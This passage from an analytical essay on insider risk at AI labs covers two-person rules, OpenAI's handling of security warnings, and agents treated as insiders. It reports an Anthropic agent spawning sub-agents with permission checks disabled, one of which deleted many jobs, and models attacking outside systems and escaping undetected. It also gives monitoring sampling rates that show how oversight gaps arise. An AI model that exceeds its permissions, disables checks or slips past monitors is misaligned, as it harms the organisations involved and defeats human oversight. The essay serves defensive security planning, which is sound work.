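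People who can see one another's work also catch errors and thefts, as non-technical employees often did in CERT's cases. Colleagues are unlikely to report suspicious work on a project they don't know exists. A company can keep some of this protection by having at least two people in each compartment who understand the work well enough to question it.

### The warnings at OpenAI

A security team also needs the authority to delay other people's work. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security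 measures. The escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in came later.

The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the account does not establish that more monitoring would have stopped the escape. Nor is it evidence about whether OpenAI lost secrets or staff. But it suggests that a company can have people who see a problem and still not act on their advice, in which case hiring more of them would not help much.

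Outside researchers described similar difficulties. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, said his team's report of a flaw that exposed users' chats languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI may have had too few people to read such reports, or it may have given them low priority.

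OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of concerns its researchers had raised.

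### AI agents with access of their own

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reduce the number of people who need access. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In August, Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the earlier example, if agents let a company halve a group of 50, the chance that at least one person is compromised would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. But the agents need access too, and they can't replace the second person in a guarded room.

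Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat such models as possible insiders. A model may use its authorised access to do harm, whether by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or by making a mistake, yet many official rules define an insider as a person. Pistillo and colleagues write about government agencies and acknowledge that harmful behaviour in artificial tests does not mean a model will behave the same way in real use. They go too far in calling the risk functionally indistinguishable from that posed by people, because nobody can bribe an agent with money or threaten its family, while a hidden instruction in a document may be enough to make it act against the organisation using it.

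Copies of an agent are also far less independent than human colleagues. An instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, so a thousand copies might all fail at once. For the same reason, a company should not count approval by two copies of one model as satisfying a two-person rule.

The commentary on the August report describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

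Each AI agent needs its own identity, so that the log shows whether an employee or an agent took an action, and which employee started the agent. Its permissions should cover only the task and expire when the task ends. An agent that starts others should not be able to give them more access than it has. Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked permission rules for agents third in importance among the areas they considered. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to take it into account.

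Logs help only if someone examines them. According to the commentary, Anthropic's monitoring software checked all of some types of internal AI traffic but at most 0.2 per cent of others. If an agent took ten harmful actions in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent, the software would have a 2 per cent chance of checking any of them, compared with 94 per cent if it sampled a quarter of the traffic. The software passed about 50 suspicious cases a week to human reviewers. A letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, noted that the earliest of the incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic found it in a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

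Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its most advanced models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Finding the right number

A company should give another person access if the benefit to its work exceeds the added risk. Suppose a theft would cost $1 billion. If one person could steal the weights alone, each extra person with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of being compromised adds at most $1 million a year in expected losses. If a theft needs two people and 50 already have access, the 51st adds about $48,000 a year, because compromising that person enables a theft only if exactly one of the others is also compromised. On these assumptions, a company with an effective two-person rule can justify giving many more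 people access. The added losses would be higher if colleagues share motives or recruiters.

No company can directly measure the 0.1 per cent annual risk per person, because one that gives 50 people access would expect only one compromise every 20 years and might not notice it. Pooling incident records would help only if developers also counted everyone with access, including contractors, cloud companies' staff and agents.

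Other measurements are easier. A company could count how many people with permission to use the weights did so in the past three months. If only 60 of 200 had, it could remove the other 140 people's access with little disruption and restore it on request. It could also record how many hours its secure sites had fewer than two authorised people present, how long vetting takes, and how many posts requiring clearance are vacant.

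To check whether the second person really reviews requests, testers could submit false ones. If they submitted 59 at random times and reviewers refused them all, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that reviewers approve fewer than 5 per cent of such requests. If reviewers approved half, the rule would be much weaker than the earlier calculation assumes.

To measure how narrower access affects research, a company could restrict some teams several months before others, choosing the order at random. It could then compare how long experiments take, how often staff wait for approval, how many errors colleagues catch, and how many people leave. If the restricted teams worked as well as the rest, the company would have good reason to narrow access further. If they fell behind, it could find out which permissions they missed most and restore only those.
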